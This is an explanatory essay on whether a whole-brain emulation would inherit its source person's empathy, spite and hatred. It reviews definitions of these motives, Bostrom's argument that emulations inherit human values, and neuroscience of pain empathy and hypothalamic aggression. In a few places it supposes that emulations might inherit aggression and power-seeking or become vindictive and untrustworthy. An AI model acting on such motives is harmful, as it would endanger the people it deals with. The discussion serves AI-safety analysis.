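# Would a whole-brain emulation keep human empathy? How its motives would depend on how it was built and run

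## What a brain emulation is, and why a copy should start with its original's feelings

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the components of one particular brain, and their interactions, closely enough to behave as that brain would. For a human emulation, the person whose brain is scanned to make the copy is called the source person. If the copying went well, the running program would remember the source person's childhood, lose its temper over the same things and react to a crying child in the same way. Nobody has built such an emulation. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed the idea for decades, often calling it mind uploading, and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom outlined it technically in a 2008 roadmap that people in the field still use for definitions.

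Building an emulation means scanning a brain, modelling how its parts work, and running the model. Present scanning methods destroy the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of all the brain's neurons and the synapses between them.

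A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how readily each one fires or how strongly it affects the others. Modellers therefore write equations for the neurons and synapses, and adjust the numbers in them until the model cells behave like cells recorded in living tissue. They also need learning rules, which describe how synapses and neurons change with experience. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo from 2026, most demonstrations so far leave these rules out, and a model whose synapses cannot change might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but not for longer.

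To run the model, a computer calculates the state of every neuron from one instant to the next. It sends the model's motor signals to a real or virtual body and feeds the body's sensory signals back into the model.

### Emulation, simulation and imitation

Many programs resemble a brain or a person without being emulations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a program that matches its target's outputs by any means that works, and an emulation as one that matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail.

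Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can pick up the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it. An emulation would have the memory itself, or would report that it had none. Likewise, a chatbot trained on a generous woman's letters will write generous sentences, but the letters may not contain whatever made her generous, and nobody should be confident about what the chatbot would do in a situation they don't cover.

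A simulation can also have as many neurons as a human brain without copying any particular person. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons) describes the largest attempt of this kind, from 2024, in which researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the full human number, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real figure. *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, 2026) describes a consortium that will instead record volunteers' brain activity from outside the skull while they watch, listen, remember and describe, and fit one predictive model of the human brain to the results. The data collection will take five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital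 twin of human* (2026), and the project has already drawn doubts about its usefulness and feasibility. Imaging of that sort cannot pick out single neurons, so even a completely successful model would not be a copy of anybody in the sense that matters here.

How much a model must contain to count as an emulation is partly a matter of convention. The web edition of the survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, roughly requires nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a realistic variety of cell types, and time steps fine enough to follow individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal. This minimum does not include learning rules or neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine, serotonin and oxytocin that change how whole groups of neurons respond. A model could qualify as an emulation and still be a poor guide to its source person's feelings. Schons, who co-wrote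 the survey, gives a longer list when writing alone, including hormones and other modulatory systems and changes in wiring with activity, and adds that no existing model has everything on it. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT who builds AI tools for brain mapping, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists have no consensus on what "good enough" means.

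The field is a long way from copying a human brain. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, reported the largest to date, the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons, and said that modelling the human brain was still out of reach. The best human sample in Zanichelli and colleagues' survey is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007 per cent of the brain, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Fly models reproduce a few behaviours, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explained to an audience excited by viral videos that nobody had uploaded a fly. Schons puts a first human emulation in the late 2040s if the work on small animals succeeds, but says it could come 20 to 50 years later. Very capable AI would shorten this, but the 2026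 memo estimates that at least about a year of laboratory work would still be needed, because tissue chemistry and cell growth limit how fast the work can go.

Zanichelli and colleagues leave the preservation of personality out of their survey. They also find that the field has no standard criteria for judging emulations of any kind, so there is currently no established way to check whether a copy is as kind as its original.

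### Empathy, and the motives that oppose it

Psychologists use the word "empathy" for several things, which causes much of the argument over whether empathy is good for people. *Empathy at the Gates*, a review of empathy's role in moral decisions, gives the usual division into emotional, cognitive and motivational parts.

The emotional part of empathy is affect sharing, which means feeling something like what another person appears to feel. Someone whose friend comes out of a driving test in tears may feel a lump in their own throat. The cognitive part is perspective-taking, which means working out what another person thinks or feels, with or without caring about it. A salesman does this when he notices that a customer is too embarrassed to ask the price. Empathic concern, which many writers call compassion or sympathy, is wanting the other person to fare well. A neighbour who calmly drives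 someone to hospital at three in the morning has plenty of empathic concern but perhaps no affect sharing.

Babies show a simpler relative of affect sharing when they cry at the sound of other babies crying, presumably without knowing whose distress it is. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* uses Frédérique de Vignemont and Tania Singer's definition of empathy, which excludes this crying. It requires the observer to be in an emotional state that resembles the other person's, to have entered it by witnessing or imagining the other's feeling, and to know that this is the cause. When the shared feeling grows so strong that the observer loses track of its source, the observer is left with their own distress, which may not help the other person much.

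*Dissociating Empathy From Perspective-Taking* (Stietz, Jauk and colleagues, 2019) reviews behavioural and neural evidence that sharing people's feelings and understanding their minds are distinct capacities. An emulation could presumably keep one and lose the other. If it lost its empathic concern but kept its perspective-taking, it would still read people well and might pass for its kinder original in conversation for quite some time.

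The hostile motives also need careful definitions. Spite is willingness to make oneself worse off to harm someone else. For example, a driver who is late for lunch stays in a parking space just to keep another driver waiting. Schadenfreude is pleasure at another's misfortune. It requires no sacrifice or action, as when office workers quietly enjoy seeing the boss's favourite freeze during a presentation. Hatred is a lasting hostile attitude to a person or group that makes harm to them seem desirable. A man who fell out with his brother over a will might still hope, fifteen years later, that his brother's business will fail.

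None of these is just a lack of empathy. The driver in the parking space stays because they understand that waiting is annoying, so spite uses perspective-taking. A person with very little empathic concern may be indifferent to others, which is dangerous but is not malice. An emulation that was colder than its source person would therefore not necessarily be hateful.

Most of these words can refer either to a passing state or to a lasting disposition. *Empathy During Crises*, a study of attitudes to refugees, distinguishes state empathy, which is feeling with someone in a given situation, from trait empathy, a more enduring capacity that can still change over a lifetime or with training. The two can easily differ at a given moment. According to *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life*, a person first has to notice an opportunity to empathise, then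 may or may not take it, and if they do, they empathise to a greater or lesser extent. Kind people sometimes act unkindly, so one cruel remark from an emulation would show little about its character.

The formal definition of a successful emulation shows another reason to distinguish a copy's dispositions from its moods. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of how neuroscience might make AI safer, takes this definition from Sandberg and Bostrom. Let x(t) be the state of the brain and body at time t. A model succeeds if, given the state x(T₀) at a starting time T₀, it predicts x(t) at all later times to within some error ε. The state can include the voltage across each neuron's membrane, the levels of neuromodulators, the position of the limbs, and the connectome with its accumulated memories. Some of these quantities change in milliseconds and others over years. Dispositions probably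 depend mostly on the slow ones and moods mostly on the fast ones. A scan of dead, chemically fixed tissue records the slow-changing structure but not the ongoing activity, so whoever starts the emulation has to supply the rest of the starting state, and could in principle start a copy of a placid person in a panic.

Taken literally, the definition is also stricter than the question about empathy requires, since the copy would have to speak the same sentence at the same second as its source would have. Fidelity, meaning how closely an emulation matches the source brain at a stated level of detail and over a stated length of time, can be looser than that. If the emulation faced the same kind of situation many times and helped, shrugged or retaliated about as often as the source person would have, it would have kept that person's dispositions.

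### The copying argument

The reason to expect familiar feelings in the copy is short enough to set out in full.

1. A person's dispositions to feel and act depend on the causal organisation of the brain (what acts on what, how strongly, and how this changes with experience) and on the inputs that reach the brain from the body and the world.
2. The emulation reproduces that causal organisation.
3. The emulation's inputs are similar to those the source person received.
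4. So the emulation starts with the source person's dispositions, the kind ones and the cruel ones alike.

These steps apply equally to the better and worse sides of a person's character. If the source person cried at other people's weddings and also nursed a grudge against a sister, the emulation should do both. The steps also lead to a copy of one individual, not of humanity in general, and people differ a great deal in how much they care about others.

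Neuroscientists more or less assume that dispositions depend on the brain's organisation and inputs, and the effects of drugs on mood and behaviour support this premise. The other two premises are more doubtful.

Poor copying would undermine the claim that the emulation reproduces the source brain's organisation. A scan might miss an important molecule, and the brain would be gone by the time anyone found out. Or the emulation's learning rules might be slightly wrong. The 2026 memo compares this second error to long-term drug use. The copy would be recognisably the same person, but with altered learning, emotional regulation and personality. The memo suggests that uploading might yield someone "effectively drunk or insane". This is a guess by analogy, since there has never been a case to examine, but the analogy is reasonable. It gives no reason to expect errors to push towards malice in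 particular, or to spare empathy.

An emulation that began as a faithful copy stops being one if its operators later edit it to work harder or complain less. The argument depends on the copy being faithful, so after such edits it supports no conclusion about the emulation's motives.

The claim about similar inputs is the one most likely to be false from the start. An emulation with no heartbeat, gut or hormones would receive signals unlike any that a living person has received, and its surroundings may be just as strange. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) raises the possibility that an emulated brain would be less moral than the physical one because its environment and abilities would be so different. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, a careers charity's profile of the subject, also questions whether human motives would last in an alien digital environment. Neither offers evidence,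 but the idea is plausible. Ordinary people behave differently when they are alone, powerful or frightened, and an emulation could be all three even if its brain were copied perfectly.

This conclusion applies only to the emulation's starting state. If its learning rules worked, the emulation would keep changing, as the original person would have. A kind copy that turned bitter after ten bad years might therefore still be very accurate.

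### The claim that emulations inherit human values

Writers on AI risk took up the copying argument early because it seemed to offer an artificial mind with motives people could recognise. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very capable artificial agent might care only about counting grains of sand. Emulations are a partial exception. Bostrom writes that a digital mind that comes directly from a human template might inherit the template's motivations, and might retain some of them even after enhancement to superintelligence. He also cautions that uploading, or later operation and enhancement, could corrupt those goals.

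Bostrom developed the idea further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* summarises the book's three reasons why detailed brain emulations might be a safer route to human-level AI than others: humans and emulations could understand each other, emulations should have similar motives and values to ours, and the slow, expensive work of scanning would give more warning. The review adds that it is easy to find flaws in each reason. On values, it warns that emulations may also inherit "undesirable properties like aggression and power-seeking". It still defends the idea, on the grounds that emulations need only be safer than the other ways of building human-level AI.

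An emulation with human motives may well be easier to understand than a sand-counting machine, and probably easier to bargain with, but it could still be vindictive. Part of the trouble is that "human values" can mean either the values people admire or the motives people have, and the copying argument only gives reason to expect the motives. 80,000 Hours makes the same reservation, noting that humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel. The 2026 memo also doubts that even a perfect emulation of a trustworthy person would stay trustworthy in such unusual circumstances.

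### Conduct and consciousness

This leaves open whether an emulation would feel anything. An emulation has functional empathy if it detects signs of another's distress and they change what it attends to, wants and does. It has felt empathy if it also experiences being moved. People dealing with an emulation depend mainly on its functional empathy, but whether the emulation itself can suffer depends on the felt kind.

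Philosophers disagree about whether a faithful copy would have both. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) takes the functionalist view that consciousness depends on causal structure rather than biological material. He imagines engineers replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with computational parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour would stay the same throughout. Consciousness might vanish at a single replacement, which seems very unlikely, or fade gradually while the person sincerely reports that nothing has changed, which Chalmers also finds hard to believe. He therefore concludes that consciousness would remain, and that systems with the same causal organisation have the same conscious states. The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce what the parts of a brain do.

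Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks consciousness is more likely to be a property of living things. In this view, emotion and mood grow out of the brain's constant work of keeping a body alive, and a program is not alive. Seth writes in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, and that a simulated brain will be conscious only if consciousness is itself a kind of computation. Chalmers uses the same example, and both accept that some properties carry over into a simulation and that wetness does not, but they disagree about whether consciousness does. Seth describes the biological position as a minority view and admits he has no conclusive argument for it.

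Predicting how an emulation would act mostly doesn't require settling this dispute. An emulation that drops its work to comfort someone feels for that person if Chalmers is right and may feel nothing if Seth is right, but it comforts them either way. Likewise, an emulation that accepts a loss to hurt someone out of spite does the same damage whether or not it feels satisfaction.

One objection from the biological side also applies to behaviour. Seth's longer paper, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's argument that replacing living parts with silicon ones will inevitably change how the whole system behaves. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals between neurons by diffusing through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to track it at an enormous number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect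 themselves from the by-products of their own metabolism. If details like these shape behaviour, Chalmers's perfect replacement parts may be impossible to make, and the premise that an emulation reproduces the brain's organisation is also in doubt. It is hard to say how serious the problem is. Seth grants that computers can approximate such processes, though not exactly, and living brains tolerate considerable disturbance. According to the 2026 memo, patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, though whether they keep their feelings for other people depends greatly on which tissue they lose.

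## How the human brain produces empathy, spite and hatred

Feeling for other people depends on particular parts of the brain. Much of what researchers know about those parts comes from studies of pain, because an experimenter can give one person a measured dose of it while another person watches. Nobody has yet traced compassion or hatred through a human brain from the sight of someone's face to a decision to help or hurt them. Researchers have human scanning and drug experiments, much finer recordings from mice, and one fairly detailed hypothesis about how the parts might work together.

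### Sharing another person's pain

In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004), Singer, Seymour and colleagues scanned 16 women while each woman's partner sat beside the scanner. They used functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. On some trials the woman received a painful shock, and on others a signal indicated that her partner was receiving one. Singer recalled in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Feeling Others' Pain* (2013) that some people had expected her to find an "empty brain".

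Two regions in particular responded both to the woman's own pain and to the news of her partner's: the anterior insula, a patch of folded cortex that helps track the state of the body, and the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere. Both responded more strongly in women who scored higher on empathy questionnaires. Areas that register where a pain is and what it physically feels like responded only to the woman's own shocks. The women therefore seem to have shared the unpleasantness of their partners' pain without feeling anything in their own hands.

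A person's own pain and pain they witness can activate the same spot on a scan even if different neurons respond to each, because the smallest volume an fMRI scanner can distinguish holds thousands of neurons. The insula and cingulate also respond to mental effort and to almost anything that grabs attention. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) used finer patterns of activity to tell the two kinds of pain apart. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025) describes how the old consensus about this overlap has weakened since. Some researchers now think the common response reflects general arousal or unpleasantness, and others doubt that the brain has any shared representation of pain.

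Electrodes avoid some of these problems. Soyman, Bruls and colleagues (2022) recorded directly from the human insula and found activity that correlated with how intense another person's pain appeared (*Intracranial human recordings reveal association between neural activity and perceived intensity*). *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* reports that in rodents, neurons in a region comparable to the anterior cingulate encode both the animal's own pain and another animal's. Deactivating that region makes the animals less distressed by another's distress.

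Another way to test the idea is to change someone's own pain and see whether their empathy changes too. In *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) gave a sham painkiller to 49 people, who believed it was strong, and compared them with 53 untreated people. The researchers then gave shocks either to the participant or to another person in the scanner room. The treated group rated their own shocks as less painful, by an average of 0.79 standard deviations. They also rated the other person's shocks as less painful (by 0.52 standard deviations) and less unpleasant to witness (by 0.44), although they had been told that the other person's pain had not changed. The left anterior insula and part of the cingulate were less active in this group during shocks to either person, but the result for the right insula was less clear.

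Rütgen and colleagues then gave the sham painkiller to 50 new people, half of whom also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the receptors through which the body's own opioids relieve pain. The naltrexone group rated both their own pain and the other person's higher than the rest did, with ratings much like those of the untreated people in the first experiment. The team did not scan anyone this time, so they could not tell which brain areas the drug affected.

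This is better evidence than overlap, but expectation could still explain part of it. People who think a treatment has worked may change their minds about how bad the shocks are. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, tried to remove expectation by telling 35 volunteers that their pills were a contrast agent for the scanner. Each volunteer took naltrexone in one session and a dummy pill in another. The researchers predicted that naltrexone would raise both pain and empathy. Instead, it lowered the volunteers' ratings of their own pain (by 0.43 standard deviations) and of their discomfort at the other person's (by 0.36). It did not significantly change how much pain they thought the other person felt, and it made no difference when they held a hand in cold water. A technical fault made the brain scans unusable.

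People's own pain and their discomfort at witnessing pain again changed together, but in an unexpected direction. It is hard to know how much weight to give this result because, as Braunstein and colleagues point out, all the placebo experiments come from their own laboratory and still need independent replication. Another group has, however, reported similar effects with the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol). If the link is real, an emulation with a faulty copy of its source person's pain system might also respond too weakly or too strongly to other people's pain. But the drop in empathy in the placebo study was moderate, and people who felt less pain did not become callous.

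### When the sufferer has behaved badly

In *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others*, Singer, Seymour and colleagues (2006) gave participants a reason to dislike a person receiving shocks, which the experiments above had not done. Sixteen men and 16 women first played a money game with two strangers, who were actually actors. In each round the participant could keep ten points or send them to the other player, in which case the points tripled. The other player then sent some points back, which also tripled. One actor returned large amounts and the other small amounts. Afterwards, both men and women rated the fair player as more likeable, agreeable and attractive.

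The participant then lay in the scanner with one actor on each side, and mirrors showed all three hands. Coloured arrows indicated who was about to get a shock and whether it would hurt. When the fair player was in pain, both men and women showed the expected response in the insula. When the unfair player was in pain, the women's response was only slightly weaker, and the difference was not statistically significant. The men showed no increase over their response to a painless shock.

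The men also had more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, when the unfair player was in pain than when the fair player was. This difference was larger in men who said afterwards that they wanted revenge. The women showed neither effect and on average expressed less desire for revenge.

A sample of 16 men is small for a correlation of this kind, and the statistical threshold in the reward regions was lenient. Singer and colleagues say that the difference between the sexes needs further testing. They suggest that physical punishment may have suited men better than a financial or psychological penalty would have. Activity in the nucleus accumbens doesn't prove that the men felt pleasure, though its correlation with a wish for revenge makes pleasure a reasonable guess.

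The men in the scanner did nothing to the unfair player, so they felt at most schadenfreude, not spite, which requires a sacrifice. Singer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people gave up money to punish unfair players. In one, a neighbouring reward region, the dorsal striatum, became more active during the punishment. Most people would call such punishment standing up for fairness, but it also fits the definition of spite. An emulation of a scrupulously fair person could therefore be willing to hurt people who seemed to deserve it.

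### A hypothesised circuit for compassion and spite

The men's brains responded to a stranger's pain in nearly opposite ways, depending on what the men thought of the stranger. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, has proposed a mechanism that would produce this reversal. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) describes what he calls the "compassion / spite circuit", whose core he places in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

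Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns, mainly the cortex, striatum and amygdala, and a part that genes largely specify, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The second part contains the innate drives, mechanisms that make some situations rewarding or unpleasant from birth. Hunger and pain are fairly easy to explain because the body can signal them directly. Social feelings are harder. A woman who hears that her sister has lost her job feels bad at once, but genes can't specify in advance how her cortex will represent sisters or jobs. The innate part therefore needs some way to detect that this thought is about someone else's misfortune.

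The proposed process begins when the brain detects a person. Suppose Tom comes home and finds his neighbour Ruth crying on the stairs. Innate detectors in his brainstem respond to faces, voices and human movement, and switch on a signal that he is thinking about another person. His brain has also learned to switch on this signal when he only thinks of somebody, so he could react to a phone call about Ruth too.

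Tom's brain must then work out how Ruth feels. Byrnes proposes that it uses a predictor that has learned, from years of Tom's own feelings, which patterns in his cortex go with feeling bad. When he turns to Ruth, his attention to signals from his own body drops for a fraction of a second, so any idea of a feeling that is active in his cortex at that moment is likely to be about her. The predictor responds to this idea as it would to Tom's own distress. Because the signal for another person is also on, the innate part of the brain can treat the predictor's output as information about Ruth. The predictor stops learning during these moments, so it stays tuned to Tom's own feelings.

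This is briefer and simpler than what people normally mean by empathy. Tom doesn't have to imagine being Ruth, and he could work out what she can see from the stairs without using the circuit.

How Tom feels about her distress depends on two more quantities. One is a friend-or-enemy value, positive for people who seem to be on his side and negative for people he regards as enemies. Byrnes thinks this value depends partly on whether good or bad things have tended to happen around the person, and partly on other influences he has not worked out. The other is arousal, a quick jump in alertness that reflects how much seems to be at stake. Someone may feel equally friendly towards a neighbour and a boss but react much more strongly to the boss's mood.

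The circuit combines these into a reward signal, which makes the present thought or situation attractive or unpleasant and influences what the person will want in future. In its simplest form:

reward = arousal × friend/enemy value × perceived pleasure

Perceived pleasure is negative when the other person seems to be suffering. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, Tom's perception of Ruth's pleasure is −0.8, his arousal is 0.5 and his friend/enemy value for her is +0.6. The reward is 0.5 × 0.6 × (−0.8) = −0.24, so seeing her cry feels bad. Now suppose Ruth has spent two years complaining about Tom to the landlord, and his friend/enemy value for her is −0.6. The reward becomes 0.5 × (−0.6) × (−0.8) = +0.24, so he enjoys seeing her cry, even though he reads her feelings equally well in both cases.

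With the same numbers, the circuit could also produce spite. Suppose Tom could lower Ruth's mood from neutral to −0.8 by making a phone call, and the bother of calling counts as −0.1 for him. If he is her enemy, he expects to gain 0.24, so the call is worth making. He would accept the same bother as her friend to bring her mood from −0.8 back to neutral.

The formula simplifies a proposal that Byrnes gives as a circuit diagram. He expects the friend-or-enemy value to come from two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as hunger and fullness neurons do. He also thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself, which simple multiplication leaves out. An extremely negative friend-or-enemy value would trigger a physical attack as well as change what feels rewarding.

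In a sequel, *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four types by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about the observer.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: wanting the person to be happy and not to suffer | Approval reward: wanting the person's liking and admiration |
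| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: wanting the person to suffer and not to be happy | Provocation reward: wanting to pick a fight |

Explaining the right-hand column requires no additional mechanism. The innate person detectors respond especially strongly to eye contact, or to someone coming up and saying hello, and at such moments the other person is usually thinking about the observer. Someone whose circuit is mostly active at those moments would learn to care more about being liked than about how other people are doing. This could explain why warm, charming people aren't always compassionate. Byrnes suggests a separate circuit for wanting others to be afraid, which would motivate people to seek dominance.

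Sympathy can also fail when the circuit is working properly. A person may not notice the sufferer, may not see them as a person, may regard them as an enemy or as unimportant, or may wrongly believe they are fine. Sympathy is unpleasant when a friend suffers, so people have a motive to let one of these things happen. The easiest response is to look away, but a person can also find reasons to think the sufferer deserved it. An emulation with a perfect copy of the circuit would have the same motive and could talk itself out of caring in the same way.

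Byrnes treats the division of the brain and the existence of person detectors as solid, and is fairly confident about the mechanism for reading feelings. But he describes the specific circuits, including this one, as "much more new and speculative" and "oversimplified at best". A revised preprint from May 2026 still describes the whole account as a sketch. Nobody has identified the friend-or-enemy neurons in any animal, and Byrnes guesses that they are somewhere in the middle of the hypothalamus.

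The 2006 experiment fits the hypothesis, but not perfectly. The rise in reward activity among the vengeful men looks like the change of sign. But in the formula, the enemy's pain still registers at full strength and only the reaction to it reverses, yet the men's insula hardly responded to the unfair player's pain. fMRI can't distinguish between two possible explanations. The insula may reflect a person's reaction to someone else's pain rather than their perception of it. Or men who disliked the unfair player may have paid less attention to the player's feelings and gotten their satisfaction from something else.

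### One system or several

Empathy and hostility might instead come from separate systems that compete for control of behaviour. Byrnes admits in *Social drives 1* that evolution could equally well have produced two, three or seven circuits for the behaviours he explains with one.

Empathy and compassion seem to depend on different brain systems. In the 2013 interview, Singer said that training people in each engaged very different networks. Empathy training increased negative emotion because people shared others' suffering, while compassion training brought warm feelings and more activity in networks for affiliation and reward. If the systems are separate, a copy could lose some of its affect sharing but keep its empathic concern, and it might be better company for people in distress.

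Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus can make an animal attack animals of either sex, and even dead ones, according to *Understanding the Role of Oxidative Stress, Neuroinflammation and Abnormal Myelination in Excessive Aggression*. A dead animal shows no pleasure or pain for an attacker to read, so these attacks can't depend on the calculation in the formula. At least some aggression must come from a separate mechanism.

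That doesn't refute Byrnes, who distinguishes stereotyped attacks from the flexible pursuit of someone's suffering. An animal can bite by reflex without wanting its victim to suffer. The animal evidence for flexible motives is stronger for compassion than for spite. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats free a trapped rat, but only if they feel friendly towards it. He found no evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to make a hated rat miserable, and says rats might have only the compassionate half of the circuit.

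Human brain scans haven't settled whether empathy and hostility share a system. *Establishing a counter-empathy processing model* compares ordinary empathy with counter-empathy, in which a person's reaction conflicts with the other person's emotion. In one comparison, a movement area on the right side of the brain was more active during empathy, and no region was more active during counter-empathy. If hostility had a separate system, some region should have been more active during counter-empathy. But a scan could easily miss a small group of neurons deep in the hypothalamus, so this result only slightly favours a shared system.

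Whether compassion and spite come from one circuit or from separate systems matters for emulations because it changes which copying errors would be dangerous. If one circuit produces both, an error that weakened it would make the emulation indifferent to people but also less spiteful. A small downward shift in the friend-or-enemy value would be more worrying, because strangers who had been slightly above zero would drop below it, and the emulation would then enjoy their misfortunes. If the systems are separate, an error could destroy compassion and leave hostility untouched. Present evidence doesn't rule out either possibility, and the brain may well use some shared parts and some separate ones.

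### Aggressive states in the hypothalamus

Researchers know much more about how the hypothalamus produces attack than about how the brain produces spite, because they can study attack in mice cell by cell. In 2011 Dayu Lin and colleagues used light to activate neurons in a small part of the mouse hypothalamus, the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus (VMHvl), and the mice attacked males, females and inanimate objects. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* (Hashikawa et al., 2017), a review that Lin co-wrote, identifies the VMHvl as a key structure for driving aggression. Silencing the relevant cells there blocks natural attacks. As those cells are stimulated more strongly, a male mouse first sniffs another mouse, then mounts it to assert dominance, and then attacks it.

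In recordings from the same area, few neurons became active specifically during attacks, even though the population as a whole controlled attacking. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) therefore modelled how the activity of the whole population changed over time. They used recordings from mice that met unfamiliar males in their home cages and summarised each mouse's neural activity with seven or eight numbers.

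In each mouse, one of these numbers changed much more slowly than the rest. It was low while the mouse sniffed the intruder, higher during dominance mounting and highest during attacks. It also stayed high in the pauses between attacks, even though the mouse's behaviour looked much the same as in the pauses between bouts of sniffing. About a fifth of the neurons contributed to it.

A line attractor is a set of stable states arranged along a line. Neural activity near the line behaves like a ball in a long trough with an almost level floor. The ball rolls back to about where it was if pushed up the side, but stays near its new position if pushed along the floor. The position along the line can therefore store a quantity, which in these mice seems to be how aggressive the animal is at the moment. When the experimenters replaced one intruder with another, the neural activity jumped away from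 the line and then returned to nearly the same place.

The floor of the mouse's trough slopes slightly, so the aggressive state fades. If activity starts at x₀ and nothing new happens, then after a time t it is roughly

x(t) = x₀ e^(−t/τ)

where τ, the time constant, measures how slowly the activity fades. The slow number had a time constant of about 100 seconds. At that rate, 37 per cent of the activity remains after 100 seconds, and about a quarter of one per cent after ten minutes. Across 14 mice, those with longer time constants spent more of their time attacking, and the time constant accounted for 77 per cent of the variation between them. This might mean that an aggressive mouse is one whose anger takes longer to fade. It's a correlation in a small sample, though, and fighting more could itself lengthen the time constant.

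Nair and colleagues found the attractor by fitting a statistical model. They acknowledged that a proper test would require disturbing the neurons, because another brain area might have been driving the slow activity. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) reports that test. The mice had to keep their heads still under the microscope and could not fight, so the researchers let them watch other mice fighting. Watching produced the same kind of slow activity, and in freely moving mice about 70 per cent of the neurons involved were the same for watching and fighting.

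After removing the fighting mice, the researchers used light to activate five of the slow neurons at a time, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart. Activity rose with each pulse up to the third, and did not fall back to its starting level between pulses. When the researchers activated neurons outside the slow group, the effect faded quickly. Activating a single slow neuron also tended to excite other slow neurons. These results show that connections within the area help to maintain the state. The stimulation did not change the mice's visible behaviour, and the results don't show that the mice felt angry.

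Nair and colleagues found a similar attractor, made up mostly of different neurons, in the same area during mating, so this kind of persistence is not unique to aggression. The brain may sustain several moods this way, including friendlier ones in other areas, though nobody has demonstrated this for compassion.

There is much less evidence from people. A few surgical reports describe patients who suddenly became aggressive when surgeons stimulated the hypothalamus or nearby tissue. These cases are rare, and the patients were already ill. Electrical current also spreads, so the cases don't show which cells were responsible. According to the review of aggression in depression, scans have also shown an overactive hypothalamus in aggressive people and in perpetrators of domestic violence. The human brain probably contains something like the mouse's aggression area, but we don't know how much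 human anger depends on it.

Anger at an intruder also differs from hatred of a particular person. In 2008 the neurobiologists Semir Zeki and John Romaya scanned 17 people as they looked at the faces of someone they hated, usually a former partner or a rival at work, and of people they felt neutral about. The hated face produced more activity in parts of the insula, the putamen (a region involved in movement) and areas of the frontal cortex that prepare actions. In some of these areas, activity was higher in people who had reported more hatred. The pattern differed from the one Zeki had earlier found for romantic love, but the two overlapped in the putamen and the insula. The insula also responds to pain in oneself and others, so an observer can't tell from its activity whether someone feels sympathy or loathing.

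### From a passing state to lasting hatred

An aggressive state that fades within minutes cannot explain a grudge that lasts fifteen years. A man who argued with his brother over a will may still hope, fifteen years later, that his brother's business will fail. He sleeps, works and thinks about other things, but the hostility returns when someone mentions his brother. His brain must store the hostility in a form that survives while he is calm, most likely in the strengths of its synapses.

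Under Byrnes's hypothesis, this can happen because the brain attaches a predictor to the friend-or-enemy value, as it does for feelings. After enough bad encounters, the man only has to think of his brother to produce an enemy signal, even if the brother is hundreds of miles away and has done nothing lately. The predictor's output can then trigger the reaction it predicts. The man feels hostile because he expects to, and that may confirm his view of his brother.

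The rewards could keep the grudge going. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes explains that people can get a reward from a thought alone. Imagining an enemy's failure might be pleasant, which would give the man a reason to imagine it again. He might also pay more attention to his brother's faults, since they justify the pleasure, and avoid hearing about his kindnesses. This inference from the hypothesis has not been tested experimentally, but it would explain why people can hold a grudge even when the person they hate does little to provoke it.

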